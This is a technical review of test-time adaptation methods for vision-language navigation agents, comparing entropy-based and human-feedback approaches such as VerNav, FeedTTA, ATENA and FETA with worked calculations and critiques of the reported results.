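Entropy can also be useful without an update. *VerNav* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a navigation agent should devote more computation to a choice. The agent prompts a small language model to judge whether each possible move would help complete the instruction. It scores each move by the logit for the answer "Yes" and takes the one with the highest score.

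Before moving, VerNav converts its small model's scores for the possible moves into probabilities and computes their normalised entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, a larger language model writes a short summary of the agent's progress and the visual cues that matter, and the small model scores the moves again with this summary. Otherwise, the agent moves at once.

With a threshold of 0.5, a choice among four moves with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 would trigger a summary, because its normalised entropy is 0.68. A choice at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would not, even if the leading move was wrong. Like any entropy alarm, VerNav misses such confident errors. The wrong move still takes the agent to the wrong room, but because VerNav's parameters stay fixed during use, the error does not become stronger or alter the agent's choices at other doors.

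In tests on R2R's unseen buildings, entropy was higher when the agent's choice differed from the reference route, and failed episodes triggered more summaries than successful ones. On a sample of episodes, adding the summaries raised the success rate by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the threshold. Using entropy to decide when to request summaries also worked better than requesting them at random or at fixed intervals with a similar number of calls. This comparison supports using entropy as a trigger more directly than the association between entropy and failure reported in AdaNav does.

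The larger model receives the same instruction, history and image descriptions as the small one, so the summaries add no information from the building. Any improvement comes from using these inputs better, and a longer analysis cannot recover the lantern if the descriptions omit it.

The extra computation is modest. An average decision took 0.08 seconds without summaries and 0.29 seconds with them, while three agents that write out their reasoning at every step took 2.6 to 26.6 seconds with the same small language model. However, VerNav is much less accurate than the specialised navigation agents. Without summaries, it succeeded in 39.63% of R2R's unseen episodes, compared with 72% for unadapted DUET.

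## Human feedback on whole episodes

In two methods from 2025, a person answers "yes" or "no" at the end of an episode to indicate whether it succeeded. FeedTTA collects this answer after every episode, while ATENA collects it only when the agent was uncertain. ATENA then lowers or raises the agent's entropy depending on the answer.

### FeedTTA's yes or no as a reward

Kim, Oh and colleagues introduced FeedTTA in *Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It treats human feedback on each episode as a reward and updates the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when good outcomes follow them.

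The textbook form of such an update moves the parameters in the direction

R · ∇log π(τ),

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole route τ, and R is, for example, +1 after a "yes" and −1 after a "no". If the agent chose an action with probability p at some step, an update of size 1 on the logits changes that action's logit by R(1 − p). For the agent that took the living-room door with a probability of 0.70, a "no" lowers the door's logit by 0.30, while entropy minimisation would have raised it by 0.18.

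This update has no natural stopping point. As the door's probability falls, 1 − p grows, so each further failure lowers the logit by more. That helps if choosing the door was the mistake, but the agent may have chosen the right door and gone wrong later. To balance plasticity (how readily the agent changes) against stability (how well it keeps what it already knows), Kim and colleagues add a gradient regularisation technique that takes advantage of the feedback being binary.

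Kim and colleagues report that FeedTTA, after a single pass through the episodes, outperformed the best agents on REVERIE that were trained only offline. Those agents received no feedback on the test episodes, so the result reflects the feedback as much as the algorithm. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on REVERIE's test split, DUET scores 52.51% without adaptation, and DUET with FeedTTA comes within about 0.8 points of IDEA's 55.12%. Wang and colleagues reran FeedTTA on the unseen validation split and got 53.85%, up from 46.98% without adaptation.

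*Remember, Replay, Adapt* (2026) reports that FeedTTA raised DUET's success rate on R2R's unseen buildings from 72% to 75% and its SPL from 60% to 65%. BEVBert's success rate stayed at 75%, while its SPL rose from 64% to 66%.

Answering after every episode is a burden on the user. Hu and colleagues note that FeedTTA's developers also explored having GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answer instead. This would relieve the user, but GPT-4o would have to infer what the user meant from the instruction, much as the agent does.

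### How ATENA uses an answer

Ko and colleagues wanted feedback that a person could give without expertise and without holding up the robot. They ruled out step-by-step corrections for this reason. Their method, ATENA, works as follows:

1. The agent completes an episode. At each step it stores the entropy of its policy and its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has made of the instruction and the views so far.
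2. ATENA averages the entropies. If the average is above a threshold δ, it asks a person whether the episode succeeded.
3. If the average is at or below δ, a small added network, the self-prediction head, judges success or failure from the average hidden state.
4. For each step, ATENA mixes the policy's probabilities with a one-hot distribution, which gives the chosen action a probability of 1 and every other action 0.
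5. It averages the entropy of these mixtures over the episode, then takes one gradient step that lowers the average after a success or raises it after a failure. The same update trains the self-prediction head to reproduce the verdict, whether the verdict came from the person or from the head itself.

If λ is the weight of the one-hot distribution, the mixture gives the chosen action a probability of

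q = λ + (1 − λ)p,

and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − λ. The best results came with λ at 0.4. At 0, ATENA would use ordinary entropy. At 1, the mixture would always be one-hot, with an entropy of zero, and the update would have nothing to change.

### What raising entropy does after a failure

The direction of the update now depends on the outcome, which removes the basic defect of entropy minimisation. But raising ordinary entropy is a weak way to correct a wrong choice. With two actions, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5, so the update can bring the probabilities of the two doors closer together, but on that prediction it can't make the other door the more likely choice.

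The mixture changes where the entropy is highest. With λ at 0.4 and two actions, the mixture is evenly split when 0.4 + 0.6p = 0.5, where p is the probability of the chosen action. This gives p ≈ 0.17, so raising the mixture's entropy pushes p down past 0.5 towards 0.17.

Suppose the agent repeatedly takes the living-room door at the same landing and fails, and each failure triggers an update of size 1 to the two logits. The table shows the probability that the agent chooses that door.

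| Failures so far | Ordinary entropy | Mixture with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

After the third failure, the agent with the mixture takes the balcony door. The agent with ordinary entropy would go on choosing the living room, with less and less conviction. (The door would not actually reach 0.17 this way, because the one-hot part of the mixture follows the agent to its new choice.)

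The effect is even stronger with three or more actions. The mixture always gives the chosen action a probability of at least 0.4, which is more than an equal share, so the mixture's entropy is highest when the policy gives that action zero probability.

Feedback on a whole episode doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Suppose an agent makes five correct choices between two doors, each with a probability of 0.80, and one wrong choice with a probability of 0.60. The episode fails, so the update lowers the logits of all six chosen doors, by 0.19 for each correct door and only 0.17 for the wrong one, before averaging over the steps. These errors can partly cancel over many episodes, because a correct door also appears in successful routes while a wrong one appears mostly in failures. Until then, a premature stop in the last room can count against every good decision that led there.

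### Whether the mixture makes updates stronger

Ko and colleagues argue that the mixture "exerts stronger influence on the selected action" than the policy's own entropy would, because q is always larger than p. That alone doesn't show a stronger influence, since the strength of an update depends on the gradient, which they do not compare.

The comparison is simple for two actions. The push on the chosen action's logit is

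p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)) for ordinary entropy, and

(1 − λ) p(1 − p) log(q/(1 − q)) for the mixture.

The mixture has the larger logarithm, but the factor 1 − λ reduces its push, because only that share of the mixture depends on the policy. The table gives both pushes for λ = 0.4. Both are upward after a success and downward after a failure.

| Probability of the chosen action | Ordinary entropy | Mixture |
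|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

By this calculation, which is not in Ko and colleagues' paper, the two updates are equal when the chosen action has a probability of about 0.73. The mixture gives the stronger update below that probability, as Ko and colleagues claim, and the weaker one above it, falling towards 60% of the ordinary update as the probability approaches 1. If the agent had only two options, all three of DUET's published confident errors, at 85.4%, 94.5% and 98.1%, are in the range where the mixture corrects more slowly.

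A higher learning rate could make up for the weaker updates, but the mixture would still give confident steps less influence than uncertain ones. This might be part of why the mixture works, since uncertain choices are the easiest to reverse.

### ATENA's results

The table gives success rates on REVERIE, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Agent and split | No adaptation | ATENA |
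|---|---|---|
| HAMT, unseen validation | 32.95 | 34.00 |
| HAMT, unseen test | 30.40 | 32.55 |
| DUET, seen | 71.75 | 84.33 |
| DUET, unseen validation | 46.98 | 68.11 |
| DUET, unseen test | 52.51 | 54.28 |
| GOAT, seen | 80.74 | 83.35 |
| GOAT, unseen validation | 53.82 | 67.66 |
| GOAT, unseen test | 57.72 | 62.03 |

DUET's gain of 21.13 points on the validation split is far larger than any gain from entropy minimisation without feedback. SPL also rose, from 33.73% to 45.82%. DUET came within 3 metres of the goal in 71.88% of episodes, up from 51.07%, so better stopping alone does not explain the improvement.

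However, the gain on the test split was only 1.77 points, even though both splits consist of unseen buildings. GOAT's gain also shrank, from 13.84 points to 4.31. The test scores come from a public leaderboard, and organisers of such competitions usually keep the correct answers hidden. If they did so here, the simulator could not have supplied feedback on whether each test episode had succeeded. Ko and colleagues do not say where the feedback for this split came from, so the two sets of results may come from different procedures. They also chose the threshold, mixture weight and learning rate from a range of values. If they did so on the validation split, the validation score would be somewhat too high.

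One published figure must be wrong. In the seen buildings, HAMT with ATENA succeeds in 57.34% of episodes but comes within 3 metres of the goal in only 52.92%. Every success should also count towards the second figure, so the second figure can't be smaller.

Gains on the other benchmarks were small. In unseen buildings, ATENA raised DUET's success rate on R2R from 72% to 75% and BEVBert's from 75% to 76%. On R2R-CE, it raised two agents' success rates by one point each. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents for these benchmarks already had detailed step-by-step guidance in training, so one answer per episode adds comparatively little. ATENA also shortened DUET's average R2R route from 13.94 metres to 12.31.

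### Where the gain came from

Ko and colleagues also gave feedback to DUET agents that used other updates. Each agent asked for feedback whenever its average entropy exceeded 0.1, then lowered its entropy after a success and raised it after a failure. Together with the results without feedback, these tests break the gain on REVERIE's unseen validation split into parts. The last column gives the reported share of navigation steps that led to a request for feedback.

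| Version | SR | SPL | Feedback requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET without adaptation | 46.98 | 33.73 | none |
| Tent | 47.55 | 33.99 | none |
| Tent with feedback | 55.69 | 38.76 | 90.34% |
| Mixture entropy with feedback | 63.70 | 42.49 | 55.52% |
| Full ATENA, with self-judged episodes | 68.11 | 45.82 | not reported |

Feedback alone raised Tent's success rate by 8.14 points. This is the clearest evidence in navigation that Tent needed information about the outcome, because the method still adjusted the agent through its entropy and only the direction of the update changed.

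Replacing Tent's entropy with the mixture came with a further gain of 8.01 points. Part of this gain may have another cause, since Tent adjusts only the normalisation layers and Ko and colleagues do not say that ATENA is limited to them. They also varied λ within ATENA, which is a cleaner test. Every mixture they plotted did better than ordinary entropy, and performance peaked at λ = 0.4.

The agent with the mixture also asked for feedback much less often than the agent with Tent. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that it "progressively gains confidence as navigation proceeds", but an agent that was becoming overconfident would also ask less often. Each success lowers the agent's entropy on the route it took and, through the shared parameters, perhaps on other routes. Its entropy on some later mistakes could then fall below the threshold, so nobody would review them. The higher success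 rate shows that some of the extra confidence was justified, but not how much.

In another test, Ko and colleagues gave feedback on 60% of the episodes and varied how they chose them. Choosing the uncertain episodes worked better than choosing at random or taking the first 60% of the stream. It also produced a higher success rate than giving feedback on every episode, which is surprising because correct feedback on the other 40% should not have made the agent worse. The difference may be noise, as Ko and colleagues report no spread between runs, or it may arise because the feedback is crude, with one verdict applied equally to every step of an episode.

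### Episodes the agent judges by itself

In low-entropy episodes, the self-prediction head supplies the feedback instead of a person. Adding it raised DUET's success rate from 63.70% to 68.11%, so its predictions helped more than they hurt overall.

An appendix compares the head's verdicts with the true outcomes of 1,763 episodes from REVERIE's unseen validation split:

| True outcome | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
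|---|---|---|
| Success | 908 | 98 |
| Failure | 216 | 541 |

The head was right 82.19% of the time. Labelling every episode a success would have been right 57% of the time, so the head had learned something useful. But it labelled 216 of the 757 failures (29%) as successes. In those episodes, a self-judged update makes the agent more confident in the route that failed, as Tent would have done. The head also labelled 98 successes as failures, and updates on those episodes would weaken routes that had worked.

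Ko and colleagues do not say that the 1,763 episodes had low entropy, so the error rate where the head replaces the person could be higher or lower. There is reason to expect trouble in the episodes the head judges, because a failure there is almost by definition a confident error. With a threshold of 0.1 and two options at each step, the agent judges itself only when it is, on average, about 98% sure. If the agent hesitated between the balcony and the living room, a person will usually review its mistake, but if it was certain that the living room was the balcony, its own head judges the episode.

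The head also learns from a skewed sample. All its human labels come from high-entropy episodes, so it has no human-labelled examples of confident failures. Its input comes from the network that chose the route, so both may misread an instruction in the same way.

For low-entropy episodes, the head trains on its own predictions. If it predicts a success probability of 0.60, ATENA labels the episode a success, and an update of size 1 adds 0.40 to the head's output before conversion to a probability. This increases the predicted probability of success whether or not the episode succeeded. Entropy minimisation reinforces an agent's choice of a wrong door in the same way.

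Ko and colleagues propose to limit the damage from wrong verdicts by lowering γ, the weight of the head's training loss. Their total loss is

L = L_mix + γ · L_self,

where L_mix is the mixture entropy, with a minus sign after a failure, and L_self trains the head. The verdict sets the sign of L_mix, which γ does not multiply. A lower γ would slow the head's self-training, but a failure that the head called a success would still strengthen the wrong route at full weight. A simple safeguard would be to ask a person about a small random sample of the confident episodes. This would show the head some confident failures, and it would also measure how often it misses them.

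*Remember, Replay, Adapt* follows the same protocol, with a threshold of 0.1 below which the agent predicts the outcome itself. Any undetected problem with ATENA's self-judged episodes could therefore also affect later comparisons.

### Whether ATENA improves calibration

Ko and colleagues state that lowering certainty after failures and raising it after successes improves "uncertainty calibration". Their preprint reports only success, path length and distance from the goal, and gives no expected calibration error or other measure of calibration. The final version's abstract repeats the claim without giving a number.

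The loss gives some reason for doubt. Suppose that one door leads to success in 70% of the episodes when the agent chooses it, because people sometimes use the same words for another room. A calibrated agent would give the door a probability of 0.70. ATENA raises the probability after seven episodes out of ten and lowers it after three, and at any given confidence the updates are equally strong. The average update is therefore upwards, whether the probability is 0.70 or 0.95, so it keeps rising towards 1.

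An ordinary classification loss that trained the agent to predict whether the door was right would give an average push proportional to 0.70 − p, which is zero at p = 0.70. ATENA's loss instead tends towards certainty for any choice that succeeds more than half the time, as does the mixture.

This example has one decision per episode and ignores effects from other updates. With small learning rates and a few thousand episodes, the agent may never get close to the limit. Calibration could still improve in practice if most overconfident choices usually failed.

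### Yes-or-no feedback in image classification

*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of answer for images. Annotators say only whether a prediction is right, which takes less effort than naming the correct class when there are many classes. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model labels a photograph of a dog as a horse. Entropy minimisation would make "horse" more probable, while an annotator's "no" makes it less probable.

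The method, BiTTA, divides the images in a similar way to ATENA:

1. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off, a technique known as dropout, to estimate how certain each prediction is.
2. It asks for feedback on a limited number of uncertain images, and keeps separate memories of correct and incorrect predictions.
3. It learns from both memories by reinforcement learning.
4. For confident images it has no feedback, so it learns from those on which the ordinary prediction agrees with the prediction under dropout.

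The separate memories stop one kind of answer from dominating. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* explains that this matters most early on, when there are few answers and most may be of the same kind. ATENA has no such memory and learns from each episode once, so an early run of failures would give it a series of updates that all raise entropy.

BiTTA's reported accuracy is 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the best rival methods. This supports the idea that a few yes-or-no answers can correct an adapting model, but the answers are more informative for images than for routes. If an image could belong to any of ten classes, a "no" to one leaves nine. An agent that chooses among four moves six times has 4,096 possible routes. A "no" at the end rules out the route it took but doesn't show which of the six choices to change.

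The two methods also share the weakness that neither collects human feedback on confident predictions. Agreement under dropout is a somewhat harder test than low entropy, because the prediction has to stay the same under small changes to the network. But a network that mistakes a dog for a horse may still do so with a few parts switched off.

### What a label can do for later inputs

A person's answer arrives after the agent has acted, so its value depends on how much it helps with later inputs. In *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) require an image classification model to answer before it can ask for a label, and the label may affect only images that arrive after it. They call this setting active test-time adaptation, "active" because the system chooses which labels to request.

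Their method, ACTOR, doesn't change the model's parameters and stores the labels in a memory. When a new image is uncertain, ACTOR finds the two stored images most similar to it. It uses their label only if the two labels agree and both images are close enough to the new one. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer or, if its budget allows, requests a label. This rule helps prevent labels from being applied to images that are too different. If two labelled photographs both show a kitchen but neither looks much like the new image, their agreement is weak evidence that the new image shows a kitchen too.

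Labels from earlier images raised the average accuracy of one version of CLIP from 61.94% to 70.67% over ten datasets. The benefit varied by dataset. Adding ACTOR to TDA, the cache-based method, raised accuracy from 71.62% to 82.28% on a collection of flower photographs, but only from 64.41% to 64.54% on ImageNet-V2. ACTOR also beat two methods that trained the model's text prompt on the same labels, by about 2.5 points on average.

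ATENA carries feedback forward through the shared parameters, without a similar check on how widely it should apply. A "yes" for finding the plant on one bathroom counter may strengthen a useful habit, such as looking past the doorway before stopping, or it may only make the agent more likely to take the route to that bathroom. Learning only the route would raise the score if later instructions led to the same place.

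Ko and colleagues do not say how many instructions in their stream share a target, but a rough estimate suggests that many do. R2R's unseen validation split has 11 buildings, and a typical building has 117 points where an agent can stop. If REVERIE's split uses the same buildings, its 3,522 episodes have about 1,290 possible endpoints, an average of nearly three episodes per endpoint. Some points have no target nearby, so the real overlap is probably greater.

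The size of the gain is another reason to ask whether repeated destinations helped DUET. The success rate covers the whole stream, including early episodes before DUET had received much feedback. If the rate rose steadily from 47%, it would have to end at about 89% to average 68.11%. That is higher than the 81.51% that people achieved on REVERIE. A fast early rise followed by a plateau would not require such a high final rate, but Ko and colleagues do not show how success changed over the stream. The small gains on R2R are a reason for caution, since repeated destinations should help there too.

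For a household robot, learning particular destinations is useful in itself. *User-Feedback-Driven Continual Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) points out that a robot deployed in one place for a long time receives repeated feedback, which models trained once on a fixed dataset can't use. An owner who often asks for the same mug won't mind if the robot has memorised the way to it. But if ATENA's gain comes mostly from memorisation, it won't carry over to a new house, or even to a mug the owner has just bought. Researchers could test for this by giving feedback on half the targets in each building and scoring the agent only on the other half.

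## Human feedback on single actions

A failed route can contain correct turns, and a "no" at the end of the episode weakens those too. Similarly, if an agent wanders into the living room, turns back and still finds the balcony, the "yes" it gets strengthens the detour along with the rest of the route. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment.

A person could avoid this problem by judging every action, but Ko and colleagues ruled this out as impractical. Wang and colleagues' method, FETA ("Feedback-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation"), is a compromise in which a person judges one action after the episode ends. A "no" rules out one of only a few options, as it does for the image questions in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*.

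### How FETA chooses a question

FETA first decides whether to ask about an episode at all. It takes the normalised entropy Ĥₜ at each of the T steps and computes how much these values vary around their mean μ:

σ = √((1/T) Σₜ (Ĥₜ − μ)²).

If the four steps of a short episode all have a normalised entropy of 0.5, σ is 0. If the values are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is still 0.5 but σ is 0.4. FETA requests feedback only if σ is above a threshold, which it recomputes from the last 150 episodes. Wang and colleagues reason that an agent that is confident at some steps and uncertain at others probably made a few unreliable decisions that one answer can help to correct, while uncertainty throughout the route is harder to fix. In their tests, choosing episodes by σ worked better than choosing them by mean entropy, with about the same number of questions.

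Within the episode, FETA asks about the step where normalised entropy is most sensitive to the logits. It measures this sensitivity by the length of the entropy gradient:

Gₜ = (1/log K) √(Σⱼ pⱼ² (log pⱼ + H)²),

where K is the number of possible moves at that step and H is the ordinary entropy. Wang and colleagues call Gₜ the entropy-gradient saliency. A simpler rule would pick the step with the highest entropy, but the moves there may be almost equally likely. The gradient is then close to zero, so a "no" would hardly change the policy.

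### What one answer changes

Let r be 1 if the person says the action helped and 0 if not, and let p be the probability the agent gave to that action. FETA's loss for the chosen step is

L = w · |r − p|^0.6 · H,

where w is +1 after a "yes" and −1 after a "no". A "yes" therefore sharpens the policy at that step and a "no" flattens it. The middle factor gives more weight to answers that contradict the agent. FETA treats it as a fixed number when computing the gradient, and it ignores all the other steps.

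Suppose the agent on the landing took the living-room door with probability 0.70, against 0.30 for the balcony door, and the answer is "no". The weight is 0.70^0.6, or 0.807. The entropy gradient for this choice has size 0.178 on each logit, so a step of size 1 lowers the living-room logit by 0.144 and raises the balcony logit by the same amount. The living-room door's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.64. After a "yes", the weight would have been 0.30^0.6, or 0.486, and the probability would have risen to 0.73.

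This weighting also changes where repeated updates lead. For a door that is the right choice 70% of the time, ATENA's updates would keep pushing the probability towards 1. FETA's updates balance when

0.7(1 − p)^0.6 = 0.3p^0.6,

which gives p ≈ 0.80. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.6, they would balance at exactly 0.70, and the agent would be well calibrated. The calculation ignores effects from other updates, and none of the measures that Wang and colleagues report tests calibration. But it gives a reason to expect less runaway confidence than with ATENA.

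FETA uses ordinary entropy rather than ATENA's mixture, so "no" answers alone cannot make the balcony door the most probable choice. That reversal also requires another update, such as a "yes" in an episode where the agent chose the balcony.

### Errors made with near certainty

Saliency shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty because the entropy gradient shrinks. The table applies FETA's formulas to an agent that chooses the wrong one of two doors. The values 0.854, 0.945 and 0.981 are DUET's confidence in the three wrong actions that Ko and colleagues published.

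| Probability of the wrong door | Saliency | Change in its logit after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.550 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.700 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 0.854 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 0.945 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| 0.981 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

FETA is well suited to the error at 85.4%, where saliency is close to its maximum. A rule based on the highest entropy would choose a step at 55% over it. FETA is less suited to the error at 98.1%, because it would instead ask about any other two-way choice in the same episode with a leading probability between about 58% and 98%, where saliency is higher.

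Suppose the agent enters the living room with 98.1% confidence, then hesitates at 0.70 before walking further in. FETA requests feedback on the second move. Answering "no" is correct and may teach the agent something about living rooms, but the earlier choice, made on the landing, gets no direct correction. If the agent is equally certain at every step, σ is close to 0 and FETA requests no feedback.

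The weight |r − p|^0.6 can't compensate for this, since it never exceeds 1 while the gradient falls towards zero. Even if FETA did ask about the 98.1% error, the correction would be little more than a third as large as the one at 85.4%. However, FETA updates only after episodes it has asked about, so it does not directly strengthen a confident error that it misses, whereas ATENA's self-judged updates can.

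It is unknown how often the question is about the move that made the route fail. In a sample of 90 questions, the simulator answered "no" to 46, so about half concerned moves that did not help. That is a useful share, but it does not show how many confident errors were never asked about.

### FETA, ATENA and FeedTTA on REVERIE

Wang and colleagues used the official code for ATENA and FeedTTA to compare both methods with FETA. FeedTTA uses feedback on every episode. The table shows the results for DUET on REVERIE's unseen validation split, averaged over three random orders of the episodes.

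| Method | SR | SPL | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.98 | 33.73 | none |
| FeedTTA | 53.85 | 28.66 | 3,522 |
| ATENA | 61.95 | 42.73 | 2,595 |
| FETA | 68.33 | 50.55 | 2,475 |

FETA's success rate is 6.38 points higher than ATENA's in the rerun, but only 0.22 points higher than the 68.11% Ko and colleagues originally reported for ATENA. With the GOAT agent, FETA reached 68.65%, while ATENA reached 60.52% in the rerun and 67.66% in the original paper. It is unclear why ATENA's rerun results are lower than its published ones. The cause may be the settings or differences between the public code and the version that produced the published results. FETA's advantage in SPL is firmer, since its 50.55% also exceeds ATENA's original 45.82%.

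FeedTTA raised the success rate by almost 7 points but lowered SPL by 5. The ratio of SPL to success rate fell from 0.72 to 0.53, so the agent reached more goals but took much less direct routes. SPL also fell with GOAT and with a third agent, ScaleVLN. This is probably because Kim and colleagues reward the outcome of the whole episode, so a detour that ends at the goal gets the same reward as the direct route. Under FETA, a detour can get a "no" even when the episode succeeds, and the ratio of SPL to success rate was 0.74.

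To find out which parts of FETA matter, Wang and colleagues replaced its choices with random ones while keeping the number of questions the same:

| Episodes | Step within the episode | Weighted by disagreement | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Yes | 56.83 | 37.63 |
| By σ | Random | Yes | 57.66 | 41.20 |
| Random | By saliency | Yes | 63.19 | 46.86 |
| By σ | By saliency | No | 65.46 | 48.42 |
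| By σ | By saliency | Yes | 68.33 | 50.55 |

How the step was chosen made the biggest difference, at more than 10 points. With random steps, FETA did worse than the rerun of ATENA, so asking about a single action is better than asking about the whole route only if the action is a useful one to ask about. Choosing the step with the highest normalised entropy gave 63.97%, which supports the argument for saliency over entropy.

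All these results come from the validation split. ATENA's gain with DUET almost disappeared on REVERIE's test split, and Wang and colleagues give no FETA results for that split.

### Smaller gains elsewhere

On the other benchmarks, FETA usually improved the success rate by one to three percentage points. The table gives rounded percentages from the same group's runs. GR-DUET is a version of DUET that keeps its map of a building from one episode to the next. The R2R-CE rows are for unseen buildings, and GSA-R2R divides its tests between homes and other buildings.

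| Agent and benchmark | No adaptation | ATENA | FETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav, R2R-CE | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| BEVBert, R2R-CE | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| GR-DUET, GSA-R2R homes | 69 | 67 | 71 |
| GR-DUET, GSA-R2R other buildings | 47 | 48 | 50 |
| BEVBert, GSA-R2R homes | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| BEVBert, GSA-R2R other buildings | 39 | 40 | 42 |

GR-DUET, in the fourth row, starts at 47%, the same rate as DUET on REVERIE, but gains 3 points instead of 21. A low starting point therefore does not explain the large gain on REVERIE. The cause is probably something about that benchmark, perhaps its brief instructions or the number of episodes that share a destination, but no experiment has shown which.

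An independent test by Yu and colleagues gives some support to the finding that ATENA did worse in the homes. Adding ATENA to GR-DUET in GSA-R2R's homes lowered the success rate from 66.96% to 65.69%, although routes became shorter. Tent, which uses no feedback, raised the success rate to 67.46%.

FETA did better when the shift was larger. DUET, trained on REVERIE's short requests and tested on R2R's step-by-step instructions, succeeded in 29.84% of unseen episodes. ATENA raised this to 31.25% and FETA to 36.91%. FETA also roughly doubled SPL, from 9.03% to 19.06%, while ATENA slightly lowered it.

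### Adapting for several rounds

A household robot would keep adapting long after its first few thousand instructions. Wang and colleagues tested prolonged adaptation by adapting DUET on REVERIE's unseen split for three successive rounds. They measured its performance after each round and averaged the results over three random seeds. With ATENA, the agent outperformed the unadapted one in the first round, but then got worse and eventually scored below it. With FETA, the agent improved in every round.

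ATENA had collapsed by the criterion in *RDumb*, even though a simulated user was answering its questions. Feedback on outcomes is evidently not enough to keep entropy updates stable.

Wang and colleagues suggest that ATENA did worse because it applies one verdict to every step. Two other differences from FETA could have contributed: ATENA trains on its own verdicts in episodes where it is confident, and its loss keeps pushing the probability of a choice that usually succeeds towards 1. Running ATENA without its self-prediction head, and FETA without its weighting, would help separate these explanations. If each round repeated the same episodes, as the description suggests, FETA's later gains may also come partly from destinations it had already learned.

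### How reliable the answers are

The simulator in these tests bases its feedback on the distance to the goal. A movement gets a "yes" if the shortest walking route to the goal became shorter, and a stop gets a "yes" if the agent is close enough to count as successful. The feedback is always correct by this standard, but the standard differs slightly from what a person would mean by a helpful move. For example, looking into a side room to rule it out can be sensible when the instruction gives no route, but it would get a "no".

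Wang and colleagues checked the simulator against human judgement on 90 questions. Three annotators judged 30 questions each, after seeing the instruction, the views along the whole route, and the panoramas before and after the action. They agreed with the simulator on 78.9% of the questions. Agreement was 81.8% when the simulator said "yes" and 76.1% when it said "no". With only 90 questions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 86%. Only one person judged each question, so the study can't show how often people would agree with one another.

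Wang and colleagues tested how much error FETA can tolerate by reversing some of the simulator's answers at random. The success rate fell as the answers became less accurate. It was still above the unadapted agent's when 60% of the answers were correct, and dropped below it only at 50%, where the answers carry no information. One reason for this tolerance may be that a mistaken "no" can make the agent less confident in a correct choice but can't, on its own, make it prefer a different one.

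An agreement rate of 78.9% is well within that range, but people's errors are unlikely to be random, so they may not cancel out the way random errors partly do. If a sunroom looks like a balcony to both the agent and the annotator, the annotator will say "yes" each time the agent heads there, and each answer will reinforce the same mistake. A homeowner would know which room is the balcony and might do better than annotators working from recorded views.

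Real users have also given feedback while an agent was moving. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2023), Suhr and Artzi had people play a game in which they wrote instructions for an agent that collects cards in a 3D world. Players could press a positive or negative button at any time, and 63.1% of the agent's actions received feedback. It was not always clear which action a player meant, so Suhr and Artzi allowed 0.2 seconds for reaction time. If an action had no feedback, they gave it the next feedback within eight actions, with some exceptions for likely mistakes. This raised coverage to 82.2% of actions. A manual check of 100 instructions found an error rate of about 7% both before and after.

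Those players were judging instructions they had written themselves, which may partly explain why their answers were so accurate. Over eleven rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Only part of this rise came from players adapting to the agent. The agent learned by reinforcement learning rather than entropy minimisation, so the study supports the use of live answers about actions but doesn't test FETA's update.

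### What the questions cost

FETA used 2,475 questions in 3,522 episodes, or one for 70% of the instructions. ATENA used only 5% more in the rerun, and its questions are easier to answer. A user can tell whether the robot reached the balcony by looking at where it stopped, whereas judging one turn means recalling or replaying the route.

The number of questions also depends on a setting rather than on how much help the agent still needs. In unseen buildings, FETA's threshold is the 30th percentile of σ over the last 150 episodes, so FETA keeps asking about roughly 70% of episodes even if the agent becomes an excellent navigator. In seen buildings, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 70th percentile, and FETA asked 519 questions in 1,424 episodes. An engineer would have to choose between these settings before knowing how well the agent navigates a particular house.

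### Trials on a real robot

Wang and colleagues also ran FETA on a physical robot with BEVBert as its base agent, in 20 episodes in an office and 20 in a laboratory.

| Place | Successes, BEVBert | Successes, with FETA | Average distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 4.30 m → 3.87 m |
| Laboratory | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4.20 m → 4.03 m |

In total, 19 episodes succeeded instead of 14. Two runs of 40 episodes with the same underlying success rate would typically differ by about four successes, so chance alone could explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues call the result initial evidence.

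The trial probably did not test how FETA selects episodes, either. FETA requests feedback on every episode until it has a record of 150, and the robot completed only 40. Unless the record carried over from simulation, the agent received feedback after every attempt.

### When users name the right destination

Yu and colleagues deal with the credit problem by asking for more information. After each episode, the user either confirms that the agent stopped in the right place or points out the correct destination. The system turns this answer into training data in three steps:

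1. It finds a route from the starting point to the confirmed or corrected destination, using the map that the agent built while exploring.
2. It keeps the route if it passes through five to seven points, which 94.5% of the routes do. This matches the length of R2R's reference routes, so a real home might need different limits.
3. It trains the agent to choose each move on that route, by minimising −Σₜ log π(aₜ⁺), where π(aₜ⁺) is the probability of the correct move at step t.

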